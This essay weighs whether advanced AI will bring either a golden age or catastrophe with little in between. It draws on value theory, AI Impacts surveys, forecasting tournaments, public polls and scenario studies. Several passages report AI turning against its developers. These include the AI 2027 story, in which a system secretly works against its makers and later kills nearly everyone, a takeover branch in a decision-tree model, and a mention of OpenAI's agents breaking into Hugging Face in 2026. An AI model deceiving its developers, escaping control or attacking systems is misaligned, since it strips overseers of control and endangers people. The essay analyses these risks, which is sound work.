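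Whether outcomes split into very good and very bad depends on how people are likely to use resources. The fact that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't support such a split, because people don't arrange matter at random. General Motors makes cars even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a car.

Evidence on how intense human experiences can be is mixed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight rises only roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure works the same way.

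Choices between imaginary lives are also some evidence against the best possible experience being a thousand times as good as the best people have had. One option is ten years as good as the best experiences of your life. The other is three days of the best possible experience, with the rest of the ten years neutral. Anyone who prefers the ten good years is implicitly judging that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had. However, people may be unable to imagine what they would be giving up, and other kinds of mind might be capable of far better experiences.

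Forethought concludes that we should be agnostic. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an earlier essay from the same group, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) think it likely that the best uses of resources will be far better than most others. On their view, near-best futures are hard to reach. But Dichotomy also requires middling futures to be unlikely, and two general objections apply to that requirement even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right.

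### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

The first objection is that different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose valorium is worth 1,000 per unit of resources and everything else is worth 1. If the people who make valorium control 30% of all resources, the future achieves about 30% of its potential, and if they control 60%, it achieves about 60%. The future's value can therefore fall anywhere between the extremes, even though one use of resources is worth far more than the others. People can also divide their own resources between selfish and moral purposes, which has the same effect.

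The other objection comes from uncertainty about ethics and how societies develop. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two theories. Under the first, the future achieves either less than 10% of its potential or more than 90%, with equal probability. Under the second, every percentage is equally likely. The combined distribution still has peaks at both ends, but it gives a 40% chance of a future between 10% and 90%, which is far too high for Dichotomy to hold.

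That calculation assumes that the best possible future is equally good on both theories. If it were a thousand times as good on the theory with two clusters, every outcome on the other theory would fall close to zero on a common scale, and the combined distribution would be dichotomous after all. But there is no agreed way to compare value across moral theories. Forethought also warns that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who gives a theory extra influence because it makes the best future a thousand times as good should give even more influence to a slightly less plausible theory that makes it a hundred thousand times as good.

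I find the objection about divided resources more convincing, because it describes an ordinary kind of outcome and doesn't depend on comparing moral theories. Neither objection rules out a weaker version of the two-peaked view, in which very good and very bad futures are each fairly likely and middling ones are less likely but still common.

### Futures that are good but far from the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve. They argue that even a rich, peaceful and free civilisation could fall well short. It might mistreat huge numbers of conscious digital beings without realising it. It might also stay in one solar system when, on some moral views, a larger civilisation would be far better.

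In one simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, although the average factor is 0.5. A future at the 99.9th percentile, used to represent the best feasible one, is worth about 0.48, and only about 1.6% of futures are worth at least half that.

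In this model, the probability is highest near zero and falls steadily as value rises, so there is only one peak. Most futures are poor compared with the best, and a few are very good. The model is only an illustration, because people would presumably try to improve the factors instead of leaving them to chance, and some factors probably improve together. But it shows that near-best futures can be rare even if outcomes don't form two peaks.

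Which future counts as best also depends on the moral view. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, common-sense utopia achieves 80% of the best feasible value if value has a low ceiling, but only 0.01% if value keeps growing with the size of civilisation, so the moral view determines whether the same society falls in the high or low cluster. People also disagree about who should inherit the future. The *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts those who think a great future must keep recognisably human values with those who would welcome a worthy AI successor.

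*How binary is longterm value?* (Grilo, 2022) uses beta distributions to show that distributions with the same average can have many different shapes. A beta distribution covers values from 0 to 1, which here represent the share of the maximum possible value that the future achieves. Its height at *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a* − 1) · (1 − *x*)^(*b* − 1), where *a* and *b* are positive parameters. If both parameters are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. Every distribution in the table has an average of 0.5.

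| *a* and *b* | Shape | Below 0.1 | Between 0.1 and 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one hump | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 1 | flat | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.5 | shallow U | 20% | 59% | 20% |
| 0.1 | deep U | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| 0.01 | almost binary | 49% | 2% | 49% |

For outcomes to split into very good and very bad, the distribution has to look something like the last row. A U shape alone is a much weaker condition, since at 0.5 most of the probability is still in the middle.

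Grilo chose the average of 0.5 to match the philosopher Toby Ord's guess that there is a one in two chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to the best future. But Ord was estimating the probability of one outcome, which can't be recovered from an average, since the average would also be 0.5 if the future were certain to achieve exactly half its potential. The curves also exclude futures worse than nothing, as Grilo acknowledges.

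In a comment on the post, William Kiely argued that the future's value is roughly binary because it could span so many orders of magnitude. He thinks a civilisation that expands through space could be worth 10⁵⁰ happy lives per century, and most other futures would be negligible by comparison. Grilo replied that a wide range of values doesn't require a probability distribution with two peaks. A single bell curve on a logarithmic scale could be centred near 10¹⁵ and still reach 10⁴². Kiely's own forecast has two peaks, but he presented it as his belief and did not explain its shape.

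### The case for compromise

The main reason to expect outcomes between very good and very bad is that people with different aims may share power or strike bargains. *Convergence and Compromise* describes a case in which most people want a common-sense utopia while a minority wants to create as much well-being as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups with different aims might also agree on a single society that satisfies each of them, such as one whose members are both blissful and wise.

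Bargains like these could move the future towards the top of the scale instead of the middle. Middling outcomes are more likely when groups want to use the same resources in incompatible ways. Two groups that want to fill the universe with shrines to different gods can do little better than divide it, and each would consider the result about half as good as it could have been.

Compromise could also fail badly. If one group gains enough power, it doesn't need to bargain. A majority might ban whatever a minority values most. Groups might also threaten to create things that others consider terrible, such as mass suffering, and sometimes carry out the threat. On moral views that give suffering extra weight, a small number of such cases could cancel out most of the good.

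MacAskill now puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of the best possible, up from less than 1% in his book *What We Owe the Future*. This estimate doesn't show how he expects outcomes to be distributed, because an average of 10% could mean either a one in ten chance of a near-best future and almost no value otherwise, or a near certainty of achieving about a tenth of the best possible value.

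An undated personal essay, *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, gives more practical reasons to expect compromise. It argues that weaker AI systems will change the world gradually and make it more resilient before any system could take over. It also predicts that AI will be superhuman at some things and not others, and that people will find it easier to trade with AI systems than many assume. These are reasonable grounds to doubt that a single event will decide everything, but the essay offers little evidence for them, and gradual change could also end very badly.

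### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humanity could lose control of its future without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to follow orders. If AI takes over these roles, people could keep their votes and consumer choices but lose much of the influence that made them effective.

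In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaced most workers, people would need income from investments or the state to keep their influence as consumers. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that relied on taxes from AI companies to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

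Trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from replacing people could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A company or country that insists on human decisions may lose out to competitors that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two stages of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but they control a shrinking share of the economy and no longer decide what it is for. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The change could therefore look like a golden age for years before it became a catastrophe, and even the milder stage would be an enormous loss of potential if it were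 permanent.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose their jobs or influence may protest, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI, and such resistance could slow or reverse the process. Expectations could cause upheaval even before the technology does, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička calls such a social break a "social singularity", which would make the future less predictable and create more possible paths, including reversals.

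This criticism is persuasive against the idea that decline would be smooth and inevitable. It answers the underlying problem less well, because strikes work best when employers need workers, and AI could remove that need. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while people still have economic power. Conflict over AI could itself cause hardship. Neither paper estimates how likely its scenario is.

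### Long-run value and living standards

Dichotomy concerns the total value of everything humanity will ever affect, possibly over billions of years. When people predict a golden age or widespread hardship, they usually mean living standards over the next few decades, which could be very high even if that total value turns out very low, or the reverse.

| Possible future | Living standards over the next few decades | Long-run value |
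|---|---|---|
| People grow rich but permanently lose control of the economy | high | far below its potential |
| Wages stagnate for two generations, then society recovers | low for most people | possibly close to the best |
| Common-sense utopia that never leaves the solar system | very high | close to the best or almost nothing, depending on the moral view |
| Prosperity, then extinction a century from now | high | almost nothing |

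The arguments for Dichotomy have very little bearing on living standards in 2050. Societies may need centuries to converge on the good, a ceiling on value matters only to a civilisation that is close to it, and valorium matters mainly to one that can decide how to use whole galaxies. Someone could accept all three arguments and still expect an ordinary mix of gains and losses over the next few decades.

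A forecast of living standards could have two peaks for more immediate reasons, such as thresholds in economic growth or a sudden loss of control over AI. Extinction would also create a separate peak, since there is no gradual range of outcomes between poverty and everyone being dead. But if someone gives extinction a 10% chance and otherwise expects living standards to follow a bell curve centred on modest improvement, their forecast has two peaks only in a narrow sense, because modest improvement is still the most likely outcome and neither a golden age nor widespread hardship short of extinction is especially likely.

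## How experts and the public divide the odds between good and bad

Philosophical arguments can't establish how likely people think good and bad outcomes are, but surveys can. The most useful series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. It asks them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% between five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, which AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) lists:

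- extremely good, for example because people soon flourish far more than they do now
- on balance good
- more or less neutral
- on balance bad
- extremely bad, for example because humanity dies out

This question is unusually well suited to testing the claim that AI will bring either a golden age or hardship. It separates good outcomes from bad ones, which the Technological Richter Scale doesn't, and it presupposes an enormous impact, so even a researcher who thinks such machines are a century away has to say how things would turn out. If researchers believed that AI this powerful would bring triumph or disaster with little in between, their answers would cluster at the top and bottom of the list.

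The table shows the first three waves, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues discuss in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Median probability of "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average probability of "extremely bad" | – | 14% | 9% |
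| Share giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median researcher became less hopeful about AI but not more fearful. However, the share who gave the worst outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9% over the same period, according to AI Impacts. In 2023, the average probabilities researchers gave to the best and worst outcomes both fell slightly.

### The average forecast

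In 2022 the average probabilities, from best outcome to worst, were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%. They had a single peak at "on balance good" and fell from there to the worst outcome. The two extremes together received 38%, and the three outcomes between them received 61%. "On balance bad" could reasonably be counted as widespread hardship too, which would raise the total for a golden age or hardship to 55%, but the remaining 44% is still far too much to call "little between".

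The number of peaks depends on the categories, though. Combining the two good outcomes and the two bad ones gives 50% good, 18% neutral and 31% bad, which does have a dip in the middle. The dip appears because "more or less neutral" is a narrow category. Few researchers expect machines that outdo people at everything to leave humanity about as well off as before, but many expect the result to be only moderately good or moderately bad.

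In an earlier survey in 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers nearly the same question. Grace and colleagues report the median answers, from the best outcome to the worst, as 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2% (medians don't have to add up to 100%). "On balance good" again has the highest median, and the median for the worst outcome is even lower than in the later survey.

### Individual forecasts

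Like any pooled forecast, this average could hide individuals who each expect two peaks, so the individual answers are a better test.

In 2023, 68% of surveyed researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of the whole sample, 64% gave both extremes some probability.

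About 35% of all respondents were fairly confident optimists. While 48% of the net optimists gave the worst outcomes at least a 5% chance, the other 52% gave them less. These confident optimists are a large enough group that AI Impacts slightly overstates its conclusion that there are few confident optimists or pessimists and that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together.

Giving 5% to an extreme also doesn't mean expecting a second peak there. Suppose a researcher's beliefs form a bell curve over five categories of equal width, centred on the border between "neutral" and "on balance good", with a standard deviation of 1.25 categories. The researcher would answer 21%, 29%, 29%, 16% and 5%, from best to worst. In the survey, this person would appear to be a net optimist who takes extinction seriously, but the forecast has only one peak.

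Grace and colleagues charted 800 individual answers as vertical bars, sorted from the most optimistic to the most pessimistic, and the answers cover the full range in between. The survey's summary figures also put an upper limit on how many researchers could have given a large share of their probability, such as a third or more, to each of the good and the bad extremes.

In 2023, researchers gave the "extremely bad" outcome an average probability of 9%. Of those surveyed, 38% gave it at least 10%, and another 20% gave it between 5% and 10%. Even if all of them gave the lowest figure in their range, they would account for 4.8 points of the average, leaving 4.2. Raising one person's answer from 10% to a third takes about 23 points, so the remaining 4.2 are enough to do that for only 18% of respondents. At most about a fifth of researchers, then, gave the worst outcome a third or more, and the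 share who also gave a third to the best outcome can't be higher than that.

Milder second peaks could be much more common. A researcher who answered 30%, 40%, 15%, 5% and 10% would have a second peak at the bottom of the list, and the summary figures don't rule out that many people answered this way. But it would be odd to describe that researcher's forecast as divided between prosperity and ruin, because it gives a good or neutral outcome an 85% probability.

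### The newest wave and the chance of extinction

AI Impacts conducted the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The most quoted result comes from a separate question about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

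The median answer doubled from 5% to 10%, although opinion hardly changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or higher. Across the three versions of the question, that share rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in the new wave. Researchers now give high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042, five years earlier than in 2023.

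The gap between the average and the median shows how much researchers disagree. In the new wave, 26% gave at least a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If those below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 14%, the most worried quarter would have to average about 50% to produce the overall average of 18%. That average therefore doesn't describe a typical researcher's view well, because a minority who think catastrophe about as likely as not pull it up.

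The respondents disagree, but their answers don't show two opposing camps. About half of the answers fall between 0% and 10%, a quarter between 10% and 25%, and a quarter between 25% and 100%, so they become sparser as the probability rises. There may be a small cluster at 50%, a number people often choose when they are unsure, but it must be much smaller than the group at the low end.

Researchers' views on the pace of AI development also suggest that the field isn't divided between people expecting paradise and people expecting extinction. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Only 9% wanted much slower progress, up from 5% in 2023. If the field were so divided, more researchers would presumably support drastic change.

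The extinction question can't show whether people expect a two-peaked future, because each person gives only one number. Someone who says 10% might expect a golden age if humanity survives, or two centuries of modest improvement. People often arrive at a two-peaked future by assuming that everything will go wonderfully in the other 90% of cases, but the survey doesn't support that assumption.

The answers are also nearly two years old, so they predate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Some of these employees are more worried than the typical respondent. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje,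 tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, so the interviews don't show how common such views are inside the companies.

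### Framing and non-response

Critics have argued that the survey produces some of the worry it measures. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the extinction questions are framed. It also reports the complaint that speculative disasters distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

Grace answers the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. On framing, she points out that half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The survey also asked about extinction-like outcomes in four ways, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. This is good evidence that small changes of wording don't matter much, but weaker evidence that the format doesn't matter, because all four versions ask for a percentage.

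Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In research connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

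Grace replies that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who haven't, which is hard to explain if the numbers come from carelessness. Her argument is convincing about the median, since so many people could hardly have picked 5% or 10% by accident. But if a list of rare events can move answers that far, the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

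The other concern is that people who choose to answer may differ from those who don't. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the newest wave, when AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses. As a precaution, AI Impacts describes the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, and it has paid participants, often $50 each. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

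A comparison within the sample best answers the concern about selection. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Respondents who were already very worried therefore can't be the reason for that figure, although people who ignore surveys altogether may differ from both groups.

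In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to judge how much response bias could matter. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others, a survey in which 40% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction would mean that only about 20% of the field held that view. The same correction would reduce the newest figure, the share of AI researchers who see at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, from 51% to 26%.

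Women were about a third less likely than average to take part in the 2023 survey, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The survey therefore overstates the probability of both extremes, but only slightly, because women make up only about a tenth of the researchers invited.

It is also unclear what respondents mean by "extremely bad". Some described outcomes other than extinction in their comments, and Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the probability. One researcher might call permanent rule by a few people with powerful AI "extremely bad", while another might call it only "on balance bad".

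### What happens when forecasters argue

The persuasion tournament tested whether debate would bring people's forecasts closer together. Specialists and superforecasters spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, but they still disagreed widely on the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
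| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1–4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

Grace and colleagues, who report these results, count 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks, and 15 experts in existential risk generally. The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few specialists, and the two groups' intervals overlap slightly.

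The result suggests that unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments doesn't fully explain why people disagree about extinction. They may trust different kinds of evidence. Superforecasters are used to questions on which dramatic change rarely happens, while specialists know more about how AI could differ from the past. The tournament couldn't settle which background leads to better forecasts here, since the question won't resolve until 2100.

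Neither group assigned a high probability to extinction. Their estimates are lower than those in AI Impacts' surveys, partly because the questions differ. The tournament asked about extinction by a fixed date, while AI Impacts also counts permanent disempowerment and sets no deadline in most versions of its question.

Asking about extinction alone misses most kinds of hardship. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. It asked 272 experts to consider 24 risks and choose the three domains they were most worried would cause harm between 2025 and 2030.

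The experts did not agree on how AI would go wrong. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous AI capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). If they had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the leading concern received only about twice the share expected by chance.

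The harms on their list also vary too much to form a single peak called "hardship." A large cyberattack could ruin many people quickly, while power could become concentrated in a fast-growing economy, and disinformation can do harm in a country where almost everyone is well off. These outcomes would score very differently on any scale of how well the world is going, so they fill in the range between the extremes.

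The study's severity ratings are harder to compare with the surveys about extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless developers introduce more safeguards. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. That financial loss is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output, so an event could meet the threshold and barely affect most people's lives.

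### What the public expects

The public often sounds more frightened than researchers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

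The poll asked about each matter separately, so its results don't show that the public expects both wonderful and terrible things from AI. Someone can find a chatbot useful for writing emails without expecting a golden age. If "likely" means a probability above 50%, more than half of Americans put most of the probability at the bad end of the range. If it means something closer to "worth worrying about", a person who puts the risk at 10% could give the same answer. The public's words may therefore be closer to the researchers' percentages than they look.

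Experts and the public also differ widely on a milder question, which the Pew Research Center asked in 2025, about how AI will affect the United States over the next twenty years. According to Portfolio, 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect, compared with 17% of American adults. The other 83% of adults didn't necessarily expect harm, since some may have expected a mixture or been unsure. Experts understand the technology better, but many also earn their living from it, and they are less likely than most people to lose from the changes it brings to work.

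The American public is more pessimistic about AI than experts are, even though it tends to expect a smaller change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI that can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public also rated AI's impact lower than experts did on the Technological Richter Scale. How large an impact a forecaster expects is therefore a poor guide to whether that forecaster expects it to be good.

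## What scenario studies describe, and how they weigh gains against catastrophe

Scenario studies describe how good and bad outcomes could come about, usually without the probabilities that surveys collect. The studies differ on what separates good futures from bad ones, and therefore on the range of outcomes possible between them.

### What decides each branch

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, sketches five futures. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), presents a decision tree that leads from today to abundance, extinction or something milder. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells one story with two endings. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) replied with a less extreme story, *A Medium Scenario*. O'Neill and colleagues turn five earlier studies into paths for GDP per person.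 The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews AI's capabilities and risks.

| Study | What decides the branch | Outcomes between the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | how capable AI becomes, then whether its effects are good or bad | three of the five worlds |
| Growiec and Prettner | whether AI can do all work, takes over, shares human goals and stays correctable | ordinary growth, or faster growth with people in charge |
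| *AI 2027* | whether a committee slows AI development down | none by the end of the story |
| Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues | how hard it is to build AI smarter than the smartest people | the whole story |
| O'Neill and colleagues | mainly whether the underlying study assumes artificial general intelligence | modest growth and widespread adoption, among others |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | whether progress slows, continues or accelerates up to 2030 | slower or steady progress |

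Aaronson and Barak's mildest world is AI-Fizzle, where AI disappoints much as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI causes a revolution as large as the Industrial Revolution but remains a tool, and most people benefit. AI-Dystopia has the same technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance and a tiny elite takes the gains. In the other two worlds, AI improves itself without human help. It looks after people in Singularia and wipes them out in Paperclipalypse.

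Aaronson and Barak add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia, just as people disagree about whether today's world is a success. A gap between the two scenarios on a chart of outcomes could therefore come from differences in how people judge the same future.

*AI 2027* makes the future depend on a single decision. A fictional company uses AI agents to speed up its own research, and in autumn 2027 its staff find evidence that their newest system is working against them. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. If it continues, a later system gains control of the economy and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. If it slows down, researchers build a system that obeys people. Poverty and many diseases disappear, but the committee controls the most powerful technology in the world. Both endings include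 an economic boom before 2030, so people could not tell from GDP figures alone which one they were heading towards.

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. Progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the committee's decision in early 2029. Most of the other predictions were on schedule. This is a respectable record for such an aggressive forecast, but it covers only the build-up, not whether such a system would turn against its developers or how they would respond. OpenAI's pauses after its agents' break-ins in 2026 look more like the slowdown than the race, though they involved far less capable systems.

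### How much room a probability of doom leaves

Growiec and Prettner's tree has four steps. AI becomes able to do every economically valuable task better than people, with probability *p*₁. It takes over the most important decisions (*p*₂). Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (*p*₃), or they begin well but nobody can correct them when they go wrong later (*p*₄). The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent disempowerment, is

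*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Growiec and Prettner choose probabilities for the four steps so that the result matches the probabilities of doom that well-known people have given, and they warn that the values for individual steps are their own illustrations. The table uses three of these sets of values to calculate the probabilities of the other branches.

| Setting | *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | Ordinary growth | Faster growth, people in charge | Abundance after takeover | Doom |
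|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The probability of doom is between 15% and 20% in all three settings, but the combined probability of the middle branches ranges from 20% to 75%. Only the last setting resembles a future divided between triumph and disaster.

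The tree also counts fewer outcomes as abundance than many optimists would. Growiec and Prettner assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. A world that cured most diseases and whose economy grew by 8% a year under elected governments would fall on a middle branch, although most people would call it a golden age.

### The golden-age case

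Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes the most concrete case for a golden age in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects them to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. His predictions for that period include:

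- reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases
- a fall of 95% or more in deaths from cancer and in new cases
- prevention of Alzheimer's disease and cures for most genetic diseases
- a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years.

Amodei predicts that AI will speed up progress in biology tenfold rather than a thousandfold, because cells and animals will still take time to grow and clinical trials will still take time to run. He argues that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and that the same few researchers often make several of them. If so, more talent should produce more discoveries.

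His argument about lifespan is less convincing. He notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75 years, and argues that another doubling would continue the trend. But much of that gain came from preventing child deaths, and rich countries have few left to prevent. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself, which medicine has not yet done in people.

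Amodei describes a "dream scenario" for poverty in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. At that rate, an income of $2,000 per person, roughly the level in sub-Saharan Africa, would rise in ten years to about $12,400, close to China's today. China averaged about 10% growth a year during its long boom. Amodei is less confident about this scenario than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions can keep technology from the people who need it.

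Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gives a looser version in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s. He also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich quickly enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

Both men run companies that would profit from such a future, which is a reason for caution about their timing. Neither presents it as guaranteed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes the dangers at similar length, including AI that escapes control, biological weapons and dictatorship. He repeats his warning that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years while it speeds up growth and science. The golden age he describes and the job losses he warns about could therefore happen in the same decade.

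### Hardship without extinction

Mass unemployment is the hardship most compatible with abundance. The growth models showed how wages can collapse while output soars. O'Neill and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, who predicts that AI will cause massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits, and "make a few people much richer and most people poorer". He blames the economic system for this, not AI.

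Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues tell a story in which AI systems become capable enough for most office jobs but never match the cleverest few per cent of people, so AI research remains hard to automate and no superintelligence appears. By autumn 2026, hiring for new knowledge work has fallen by more than two thirds while the stock market booms. Reported unemployment is still only 6% that winter, because companies stop hiring long before they start firing. By the following summer, 46% of people aged 25 to 30 have no close human friends, and many spend their days with AI companions.

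Events have moved more slowly than the story, though its order has held up better than its speed. The story describes a two-thirds fall in hiring across knowledge work. By August 2026, payroll records showed a far smaller fall in employment, concentrated among young workers in exposed occupations. The comparison is rough because employment changes more slowly than hiring, but a two-thirds fall in hiring would have been hard to miss.

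Power can also be concentrated in a prosperous society. In Aaronson and Barak's dystopia, as in gradual disempowerment, rulers no longer depend on people who can refuse orders. The happier ending of *AI 2027* has the same weakness. Everyone has enough to live on, but a handful of people decide what happens next. Whether that is a golden age depends on how they use their power and whether anyone can replace them.

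Even AI that cares about human welfare could make many people miserable, because people disagree about what welfare is. Growiec and Prettner compare three goals it might adopt. If it maximised total well-being, it could create an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average well-being, it might keep the population small, through anything from birth control to killing. If it cared only about the worst-off person, it would redistribute until everyone had the same amount. All three goals are respectable positions in moral philosophy, but a sufficiently powerful system could pursue any of them to an extreme.

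Misuse is harder to combine with abundance, at least while the damage lasts. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gives the example of AI systems with the skills of top biochemists helping someone to design a virus ten times as deadly and as contagious as smallpox. A pandemic of that kind would wreck an economy for years, though a smaller one might not. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people and cost the United States nearly 4% of its GDP. An economy growing by 10% a year would make up that financial loss in about five months, but growth could not make up for the deaths.

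### Why a scenario is not a probability

A detailed story is usually less likely than it feels. If a scenario needs ten independent things to happen and each is 80% likely, the chance of all ten is 11%. But people often judge a story to be more likely when it has more detail. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then break off relations with the United States. Another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave a higher probability, even though an invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break for any reason.

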